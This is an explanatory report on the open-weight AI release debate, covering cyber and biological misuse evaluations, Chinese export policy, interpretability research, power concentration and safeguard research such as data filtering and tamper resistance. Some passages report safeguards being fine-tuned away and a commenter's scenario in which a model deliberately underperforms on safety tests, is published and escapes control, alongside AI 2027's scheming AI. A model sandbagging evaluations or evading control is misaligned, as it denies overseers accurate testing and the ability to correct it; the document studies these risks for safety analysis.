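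Computer security is the better case for openness. A model that finds a flaw in a program is as useful to the program's maintainers as to an attacker, and one repair can protect millions of users. But repairs may not keep up with discoveries. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his views after "Black October", a surge in disclosures of critical flaws that he saw as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He cites a report that emergency responders were strained, but he thinks this looks like the system working. He also expects discoveries to keep rising for a long time before they level off. Closed models find flaws too, so the surge does not show how much open models contributed.

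Supporters of restriction reply that defenders can have powerful models without public weights. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November 2026, describes a closed model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, with expanded access for trusted defenders. Such access gives defenders a head start over attackers who rely on open models. It helps less where nobody installs the fixes, as with old hospital equipment, or where a small organisation cannot get access.

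Software can be fixed with an automatic update, but after a new virus starts to spread, researchers have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. This defence has to work almost everywhere to stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Anthropic therefore fears that attackers will have a strong advantage.

Some biological defences act earlier, though. Companies that make DNA to order can check customers' identities and look for dangerous sequences. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that much better screening could remove most of the risk from amateurs, but not once AI can help with advanced weapons research. Alexander adds that the median attack in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups killed no one, and that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale.

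Hacking is far more common than biological attacks, and AI is already good at it, but defenders can repair much of the damage. Biological attacks are rare and usually fail, but a successful one could do irreparable damage. *L* is so large in biology that any rise in *p* would make the case for restriction stronger there than in computer security.

### Can one country's restriction work?

The best open-weight models come from China, so an American law could keep American models private while criminals download Chinese ones. A restriction fails if even one company releases a dangerous model. If ten developers can build such a model and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%.

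A US ban on using Chinese models would not solve this, because criminals would ignore it. Mowshowitz opposes such a ban, and says that making American hosting companies liable for Chinese models would drive business to competitors without accomplishing anything.

A country that restricts release on its own can still delay the spread of dangerous abilities in areas where it is ahead. American closed models are still months ahead of open ones in hacking. That lead would disappear at once if American companies published their best models, but Chinese companies would not erase it by publishing everything they have now. A permanent restriction would need other countries to join, and Anthropic says testing would have to be global, with China taking part.

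China has its own reasons to control release. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that officials had discussed new export limits at meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The same month, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and control. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concluded that the government had not decided how to balance them.

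In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including language models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of tools for generating malicious code and require companies to register certain other exports in advance. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The stricter oversight would apply when a company transfers the technology itself, although DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly.

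Chinese companies have also become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax held back some abilities from the public version of its M4 model and that DeepSeek set stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The report comes from the Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible.

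These measures weaken the claim that China will publish whatever America withholds. But they look more like licensing than a ban, and they have not kept dangerous abilities private. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about two weeks after the news of DeepSeek's and MiniMax's registrations, and AISI found that the model did not refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks.

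## Why do others of them want models released openly?

People in the AI safety community who support open release accept that criminals can use a published model. They think withholding weights makes worse disasters more likely, because only a few companies and governments could then work on making AI controllable, and they would eventually control the AI itself.

Many companies support open models for commercial reasons, so their support is weak evidence about safety. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that Nvidia benefits when many customers train models and none grows strong enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face's business is hosting shared models. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money.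 OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, since free models threaten their valuations. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, admits he has a stake too, calling open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own.

### Safety research that needs the weights

Interpretability researchers work out how a language model reaches its output by studying its activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. One of their simplest tools is a probe. To build one, they might run a model on a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, recording the activations at one layer for each statement as a list *h*. They then search for a second list, *w*, such that multiplying each number in *w* by its counterpart in *h* and adding up the results (*w · h*) gives a high total for true statements and a low total for false ones. If *w* also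 separates true from false statements that weren't used in the search, the activations carry information about truth. A probe like this might detect when a model gives an answer that its activations represent as false.

A working probe does not prove that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers can add a multiple of *w* to the activations as the model runs and see whether its answers change. Fine-tuning studies change the weights instead. A researcher might train a model on a narrow set of bad examples to see whether it starts to misbehave elsewhere, or measure how much training an attacker would need to remove a safeguard. A customer who sees only a closed model's text cannot run a probe, and can fine-tune the model only if the provider offers that.

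Beren (2023), in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment*, considers what would have happened if developers had stopped publishing large language models in 2019, after Google's BERT. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI do what its designers intend, could still have probed BERT and studied image-recognition networks. But they would have lost almost all the later interpretability work on language models, much of which used GPT-2 and Llama. The lost work would have included advances in sparse coding, which breaks a model's activations into parts that people can recognise.

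Beren thinks restriction would slow safety work more than the race to build stronger AI. Companies have a commercial motive to improve their models whatever anyone publishes, and an API is enough to build most products. There is no such motive for alignment research, which usually requires access to a model's internals. He estimated that even the largest laboratories each had at most about 50 people working on alignment and interpretability, while universities and hobbyists had orders of magnitude more people who could contribute. He also expects outsiders to try a wider range of ideas, because laboratory staff work in large teams and follow one another closely. He overstates his case when he writes that almost nothing can be done to align a model through an API, since outsiders can at least find a closed model's failures and test monitoring systems on it.

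His view depends on open models staying well behind closed ones. He would oppose publication if open models led the field, or if developers published agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's open model nearly caught up with the best closed models in 2025, only months after they had pulled ahead. By December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind, so his first condition still held, but by a much smaller margin.

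Outsiders with access to weights made two useful findings about safeguards in 2025. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT researcher Casper reports that the best safeguards added after a model's main training usually withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights. Researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, working with Casper, instead removed information about biological hazards from the training data, and their model resisted tampering about ten times better than models with the earlier safeguards. Casper calls the result a proof of concept and warns that filtering data accurately on a large scale is very hard.

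Researchers could make these findings only by trying to train the safeguards away. But both findings are about protecting open models, a problem that strict restriction would largely avoid. They would still matter if someone stole a closed model's weights. The filtering experiment also did not need any company to publish its best model, because researchers test a change to the training data by training a model on the changed data.

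Some people who fear open release still accept much of the research argument for it. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a forum post, calls open source key to progress on interpretability, even though its author expects attack to outpace defence in the long run.

Safety researchers may not need the largest models for this work. The commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* who doubted these models' value to safety research found people using models with 8 billion or 32 billion weights. The post's author replied that people also used a Llama model with 70 billion and would move to somewhat bigger ones. If the commenter is right, developers could preserve most of the research benefit by publishing good small models and keeping their largest ones private. Small models reach dangerous abilities later, and the commenter thinks developers could remove biology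 from the small models' training data without losing many customers. The commenter does expect large open models to become more useful to researchers as the tools for studying them improve.

### Could vetted researchers do the work instead?

Researcher access would let vetted outsiders send an experiment to a company's computers, which would run it and return the recorded activations. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests limiting access in high-stakes areas to approved users and uses, as some medical databases do, but says this would need careful new design for AI.

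Vetted access would weaken the case for publication. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* supports tolerating open release largely because it helps safety research, but says that better access for safety researchers would make the benefits of open release "substantially lower". For the largest models, vetted access could be more useful than a download, because the company could also supply the computers.

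Supporters of open release object that the company would choose the researchers and could turn away its critics. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recalls that Anthropic reversed course after researchers criticised it for altering a model's behaviour without telling users. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that Anthropic had assumed the decision was its to make. He argues that an institution that controls access to the best technology can start to see itself as the one that governs it.

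An independent panel could choose the researchers instead, much as committees allocate time on large telescopes. That would reduce favouritism, but a law or contract would have to make companies accept the panel's choices. The panel might also favour established researchers, while Beren expects many of the new ideas to come from students and hobbyists. If two teams disagreed about a closed model, a third could check their work only if the company still ran that version and gave the third team access.

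*Who gets to understand AI*, from the non-profit laboratory Ai2, argues that trust in AI should rest on evidence that independent researchers can examine. Ai2 says these researchers need a model's data, code and intermediate versions as well as its weights. Even most open-weight releases would fall short of that standard. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins universities have used the weights, internal representations and training data of Ai2's Olmo models.

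### Concentration of power

AI could help a small group seize power or gradually make everyone else powerless. The head of an AI company could train hidden loyalties into models that a government relies on, then use them to take control. A president with an army of obedient AI systems would not have to worry about soldiers refusing an illegal order. If AI did nearly all valuable work, people could no longer bargain by withholding their labour, and governments would have less reason to care what they wanted. A group that gained power in one of these ways might be impossible to remove, so some people in the AI safety community treat this as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

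Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has developed this argument since his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, links the two aims by arguing that free and decentralised societies do well when defence is easy, whereas when attack is easy, people fight until the strongest takes over.

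Buterin also warns that a central authority set up to prevent disasters can cause them. His example is the World Health Organization, which he says refused for years to accept that COVID-19 was airborne. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and that governments tend to exempt them from safety rules. But he does not think spreading AI widely is enough. Without better defences, the danger of attack would remain, and someone could use that danger to take permanent control as everyone's protector.

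In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies this to the forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others. In its bad ending, the leading AI secretly spreads biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the forecast gives the AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease fourfold, quick detection and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. He thinks the combined 18-fold cut would stop even measles from spreading. These are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works equally well alongside the others.

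Buterin concludes that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Spreading the technology would therefore help keep people safe. He still wants to slow down superintelligent AI, and does not think advancing the most capable AI is good just because someone does it openly. His argument supports open models that trail the leading ones more than a race to publish the strongest model first.

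*Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that in the scenario the best AIs are all allied and would develop the defensive technologies. Those AIs could fail to produce a defence that stood in their way, or produce a poor version. Buterin's plan needs several capable AIs that are independent of each other, and a thousand copies of one open model would not meet that need if they shared a flaw.

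Buterin says the most compelling objections to his 2023 essay came from the AI safety community, which argued that his defences might take decades while superintelligence could be six years away. He accepts that some regulation may be needed in that case. He did not think SB 1047 threatened open source, because its cost thresholds limited it to the most powerful models, but he considered training cost a fragile measure of danger.

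### How much power do weights give without computers?

People who download a model still need chips to run it. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that computers became smaller and more widely distributed in the 1970s, while AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. This trend favours organisations that are already wealthy.

Lambert made a related argument in April 2026, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, to calm fears about an open model as good as Mythos. He argued that reproducing the effects of such a system takes not only the weights but also a "harness", the software that gives a model tools and lets it act as an agent, and enough computing power to run it all. He guessed that a model with eight trillion weights would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost around $10,000 a day,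 or $3.65 million a year. Far fewer people could pay for that than could download the file. He expected such a model to give better tools to the best attackers, but not to everyone with an internet connection.

His estimate, which he stresses is rough, is less reassuring about organised criminals and states, many of which can afford $10,000 a day. An attacker could also rent a small share of a cluster from a hosting company, although the host might notice the attack. The harness may not be much of a barrier either, since Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5 in some of AISI's tests by autumn.

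The high cost of running a model also weakens the case for release, because a university that cannot afford the chips cannot study the model. The cost limits how far publication can spread power, too. Suppose AI does most of the world's work and each copy of a model needs 100 chips. If the weights were published, a university with 100 chips could run one copy, while a company with 100,000 chips could run a thousand, giving it a thousand times the workforce.

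Smaller users would still gain some independence, since nobody could withdraw the model from them and hosting companies would compete to run it. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander says only open weights let users truly own an AI, and that they could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He thinks people could stay free without open weights, but would have fewer and harder ways to do it. CoinGape reports that Buterin wants a strong ecosystem of open models that run on consumer hardware, to reduce the risk of corporate or military dominance.

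Supporters could also try to spread the computing power. Buterin favours public AI projects that would distribute abilities widely. Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, asked the US Senate for more funding for open research and warned about growing secrecy and privatisation. Artzi explains that money is a weak point for open models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a model requires expensive hardware and electricity. People who depend on open models for their freedom therefore depend on whoever pays for the next one. Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy has supported many of the companies that now pay for these models.

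Lambert also argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that good open models reduce the prices closed laboratories can charge, which leaves them less profit to reinvest and makes investors less willing to fund them. He expects this to slow progress towards the most powerful AI and give society more time to prepare. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* treats this effect as possible but speculative, and notes that open models also help people outside the companies make AI more capable.

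### Scrutiny and early warning

The July 2026 industry letter in support of open weights warned that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Lambert argued in Interconnects that strong open models make it easier to judge the danger of a system like Mythos, which Anthropic had shared with only a few partners. He did not think the world could keep relying on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure.

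Open models may also give an early warning. When thousands of people try out a model, they are likely to find dangerous abilities that its developer missed. Critics say this lets people exploit those abilities sooner. Beren replies that someone will find them eventually, and that the real problem is creating them. If people find them in a weaker model, the damage should be smaller and governments can respond before a stronger one arrives. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* adds that greater public awareness of AI could help prevent people from using it to stage a coup.

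Image generators show the limits of this hope, because the harm to victims was already severe by the time the warning came. Casper considers nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, including those of children, one of the first areas where AI has had truly widespread and devastating effects. He cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that offenders prefer open models for making images of child abuse because they can run them offline, with little chance of moderation or detection.

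A warning is also useful only if there is time to act on it. Alexander's case for waiting relies on AI making attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Getting from one to the other takes about nine doublings. Buterin says that in mid-2025 the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. If attackers' effectiveness doubled at the same rate, governments would have more than five years to act. If it doubled every month, they would have nine months. Neither figure is a forecast, because task length is only a loose guide to the danger of an attack.

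In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander expects that well-aligned closed models, if anyone manages to build them, will show about six months in advance what open models will be able to do. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that open models lagged closed ones by four months on average. Alexander does not apply his wait-and-see approach to an AI takeover, because a superintelligent AI would try to hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

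A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* describes how an open model could end up running outside human control. A capable model deliberately does badly on its developer's safety tests, the developer publishes it, and copies spread beyond anyone's control. Outside researchers might discover the deception by studying the weights, but only after the developer had published them.

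## How much danger do open models add, and can they be made safer?

The case for restriction depends on how much publishing a model adds to the risk of a catastrophe. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) found existing research insufficient to estimate this for most kinds of misuse, and proposed six steps for doing so. Its 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

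### One threat in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on attackers who use AI to find flaws in software:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. A lone hacker, a small group or a state uses a model to search programs for flaws automatically.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers already had tools that search for flaws, some of them free. They need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
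3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in several layers, run the same search tools themselves and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the group knew of no case in which an attacker had successfully used an open model this way. It was also unclear that closed models were much safer, because a provider can't easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a security engineer doing the same.
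5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can use language models too, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
6. State the assumptions. The group assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and pay to use them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that open models added little risk here. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image models could be adapted to depict a particular person, and many ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. Such images had already harmed people, and the group saw no easy defence against them.

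They also checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against the six steps and found all but one incomplete. The incomplete studies included the Centre for the Governance of AI's 2023 discussion of cyberattacks and SecureBio's 2023 study of Llama 2. The group pointed out that an incomplete study can still be right, but it cannot show by itself that open models have made the world more dangerous.

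The framework is a limited guide to release decisions because it does not compare the added risk with the benefits of publishing, and it cannot cover harms that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also left out AI takeover, the danger that most worries many people in the AI safety community.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Early studies of biological risk tested whether language models help people plan an attack. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, had teams posing as attackers plan one, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Kapoor and colleagues cite this study and a similar one from OpenAI as finding that the models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack, and add that information may not be the main obstacle. The models tested are long out of date, and a written plan doesn't show whether its author could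 carry it out.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical work instead. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to have access to either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then offered, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

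The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others.

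The AI group also tended to get further before failing. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

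The trial was weaker than its size suggests because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to do so. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten successes in the AI group. The pooled estimate is more informative because it makes a very large benefit from these models unlikely, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

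The results apply to open models only indirectly. A closed model without filters is a reasonable stand-in for an open model of the same ability, but the best open models of late 2026 are well ahead of anything from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They studied beginners, so the trial does not show how much a trained biologist would gain. They also supplied the equipment and materials and tested the tasks separately, which made the work easier than a real project.

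### OpenAI tries to misuse its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained copies of the larger version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch.

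They compared the altered copies with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered model almost never refused a request. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored slightly above o3 on one and below it on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

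The extra training made little difference to hacking ability, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. None of the models, including o3, got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss.

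The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not alter the rival models in the same way. They may also have underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, because their training data was limited, their tools were basic, and most of their tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. As Transformer notes, no outside body oversaw the decision, though DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

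Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider a model's total danger as well as the danger it adds, because small additions can build up over many releases. They expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued. Their reassuring result was for a model roughly as capable as o3, and open models have since passed that level.

### Hacking tests in 2026

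Less than a year later, an open model, Kimi K3, did get through a simulated corporate network. UK AISI and CAISI gave it ten attempts, and it completed all 32 steps once. It averaged 17 steps. GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, averaged 11. The two most reliable closed models completed all the steps in six and seven of their ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. However, the test included only ten attempts, so K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and an attack route its builders had deliberately included, so a real company would usually be harder to attack.

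The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2, which had failed every challenge in a set of multi-stage attacks. On a harder set, K3 made progress but had no verified success.

Open models seem weakest at long attacks, which require combining many skills. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were further behind on the simulated network than on short, narrow tasks. Clark suspects that open models are worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has an interest in that conclusion, but AISI's measurements are consistent with it.

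K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. AISI found it level with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks with stronger defences, a standard no open model had reached before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot's curbs on hacking, described in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), may have held K3.1 Pro back, but only Moonshot could check this by comparing versions with and without them.

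Repeating Kapoor and colleagues' steps for hacking with this evidence suggests that open models add more risk than they did in 2024. The threat has widened from finding flaws to carrying out much of an attack. Defence has also become easier. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

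The assumptions have held up less well. Defenders with early access to the best closed models still have better tools than people who rely on open ones, but the advantage lasts only months. It is also harder to assume that better models won't change the balance between attack and defence. AISI says that two closed models from the spring of 2026 showed some of the largest improvements it has seen in carrying out long attacks, and an open model reached June's level by November.

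These tests measure what a model can do in a simulation, not how often people use it for crime. They also cover only hacking. The gpt-oss study does cover biology, but it is more than a year old, so its results are weak evidence about K3 or K3.1 Pro.

### Misuse so far

Open models have clearly done harm through fake sexual images, but evidence of other misuse is thin. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face from which people had deliberately removed the safeguards, and Transformer counts hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone. These figures show how easily people can remove safeguards, but they do not measure harm, since people also want such models for fiction or security research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found open models adapted specifically for malicious tasks. *Beyond the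 Binary*, a 2025 report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models in breach of the licence.

The same report found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by July 2025, but warned against treating that as proof of safety. Developers cannot monitor how people use open models, so a lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones.

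### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The tenfold gain in tamper resistance that Casper reported from filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on ordinary data and the others on data with most of the text on hazardous biology removed.

To find that text, the researchers first had a program search for terms that often appear in papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents passed this check and needed no further review. A small language model then read the rest and decided which to remove. The whole filter used less than 1% as much computing as training the main model.

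For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total, including a lot of harmless biology. For the final stage, they compared removing every flagged document, which took out 9.4% of the total, with using the second check, which took out 5%.

The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the standard multiple-choice test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also used a format in which the model never sees the choices together. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on other subjects did not fall.

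The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant scientific text. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened safeguards added after the main training. This durability matters for companies that adapt an open model to their own work, because they could otherwise remove its protection by accident.

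Filtering failed when the researchers put a passage containing the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models could then use it almost as if they had already known the subject. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could find them too, so the model may not add much. How much it adds depends on whether a model without the background knowledge searches as well as one with it. Human experts search better than beginners, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models.

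Filtering worked better when combined with "circuit breaking", which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous material. This added training kept the models from using the dangerous passages in the prompt. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and gave it the dangerous information.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often increased the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps by making them more familiar with the vocabulary.

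It is unclear how much protection 300 million tokens represents, since someone who can train a model for a hundred steps can usually train it for thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material may be the real obstacle, because the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain. That might stop an amateur, but a state or a well-funded group could pay for it.

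The experiment also used small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as they do. They could only read text and were weaker than other open models of their size. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or work out the missing facts from harmless ones.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction and found that the two did about equally well on biology. Half the data may still be enough for a model to learn the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering matter, but developers rarely publish them.

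Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. Specialised facts appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove those documents without losing much else. A model's rudeness or willingness to help with crimes does not depend on rare facts, and in experiments, filtering out toxic text has not made models reliably safer. Hacking skills are hard to filter out because they overlap with the skills needed to defend computers.

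### Changing a finished model

Tamper-resistant training would be more convenient than filtering, since a developer could apply it without retraining the model from scratch, but results so far have been disappointing. New methods often fail much sooner in other teams' tests than in their inventors' own, according to Casper and colleagues, so the inventors' results are a poor guide to how a method would perform after release. The methods that last longer tend to make the model less fluent or less knowledgeable.

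The realistic aim is to make a safeguard expensive to remove. But Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If attackers have no trouble finding suitable data, a safeguard that withstands ten times as many steps may hardly change who can remove it.

AE Studio, an American software company, and Anthropic have worked on modular training, which aims to confine knowledge of a dangerous subject to a separate part of the network. A developer could remove that part before publishing the weights and keep it in a closed version for approved customers, such as vaccine researchers, without training two complete models. But removing it would protect the public version only if little of the knowledge had spread to the rest of the network. Modular training would probably also share filtering's main weakness, since a model without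 the dangerous part could still use the information if it were included in a prompt.

### Releasing by level of danger

Because safeguards inside the model are unreliable, some researchers want to change how developers decide whether to release one. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release conditions that are stricter for more capable models. A developer would publish a model only if there were credible evidence that society could manage the risks. That decision could change as defences improve. For example, a model that is too dangerous to publish while companies sell DNA without checking orders might be acceptable once they screen every customer.

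This would need a shared standard among developers, because one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The report's example of weak voluntary rules is Meta, which released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

Researchers are also looking for technical ways to publish a model in stages. A company might publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could use the model without the company. But outsiders might reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there were only a few. The model would also be slow, because data would have to travel back and forth for every word. Other proposals would tie a model to particular chips or publish it in encrypted form, but current methods of running encrypted models only work for models with up to tens of millions of weights.

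### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open models safer. The group includes researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Hugging Face and the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

| Area | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which dangers filtering can prevent; how to filter huge datasets in many languages and media; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
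| Tamper-resistant training | How to remove knowledge for good; how to give a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it from using dangerous information that it finds or receives |
| Testing altered models | How to build reliable common tests; which alterations reveal the worst case; how to identify the attacks and defences that matter most; how to test thousands of models |
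| Staged release | Whether outsiders can reconstruct the withheld parts; how to make split models fast and cheap; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models | How to make hidden marks that survive alteration; how to work out which model another came from; how to prove what training a model had |

Problems with testing affect every estimate of marginal risk. Testers have to include altered versions of a model, but there is no agreement on which alterations to try or how much effort to put into them. A dangerous model can look safe if testers make only a poor attempt to misuse it.

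If investigators found an AI system behind an attack, they would want to trace it to the public model it came from and to whoever had changed it. Tracing could show which releases cause harm, and so replace some of the guesswork about marginal risk with evidence. But existing hidden marks can disappear when someone alters a model, and checking every model on Hugging Face against every other would take millions of comparisons.

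Few developers report using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues looked at the documents for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. The documents for six models mentioned, at least briefly, selecting training data for safety. Only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported testing what hostile training could do to its model, and none of the documents mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing copies. Some developers may have done more than they documented, and the survey predates Moonshot's staged release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

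Casper and colleagues say companies have little commercial reason to do this research. A good safeguard would benefit every developer and the public, but the company that paid for it would get a product that determined users could still alter.

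## Where do AI safety groups stand now, and what divides them?

People who accept the same evidence about misuse and safeguards still disagree about releasing models. Alexander writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral. He knows of none that focuses its activism on opposing open weights, though he says he may have missed one. A few have proposed policies that would rule out some open models, but they present this as a side effect.

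### What surveys have found

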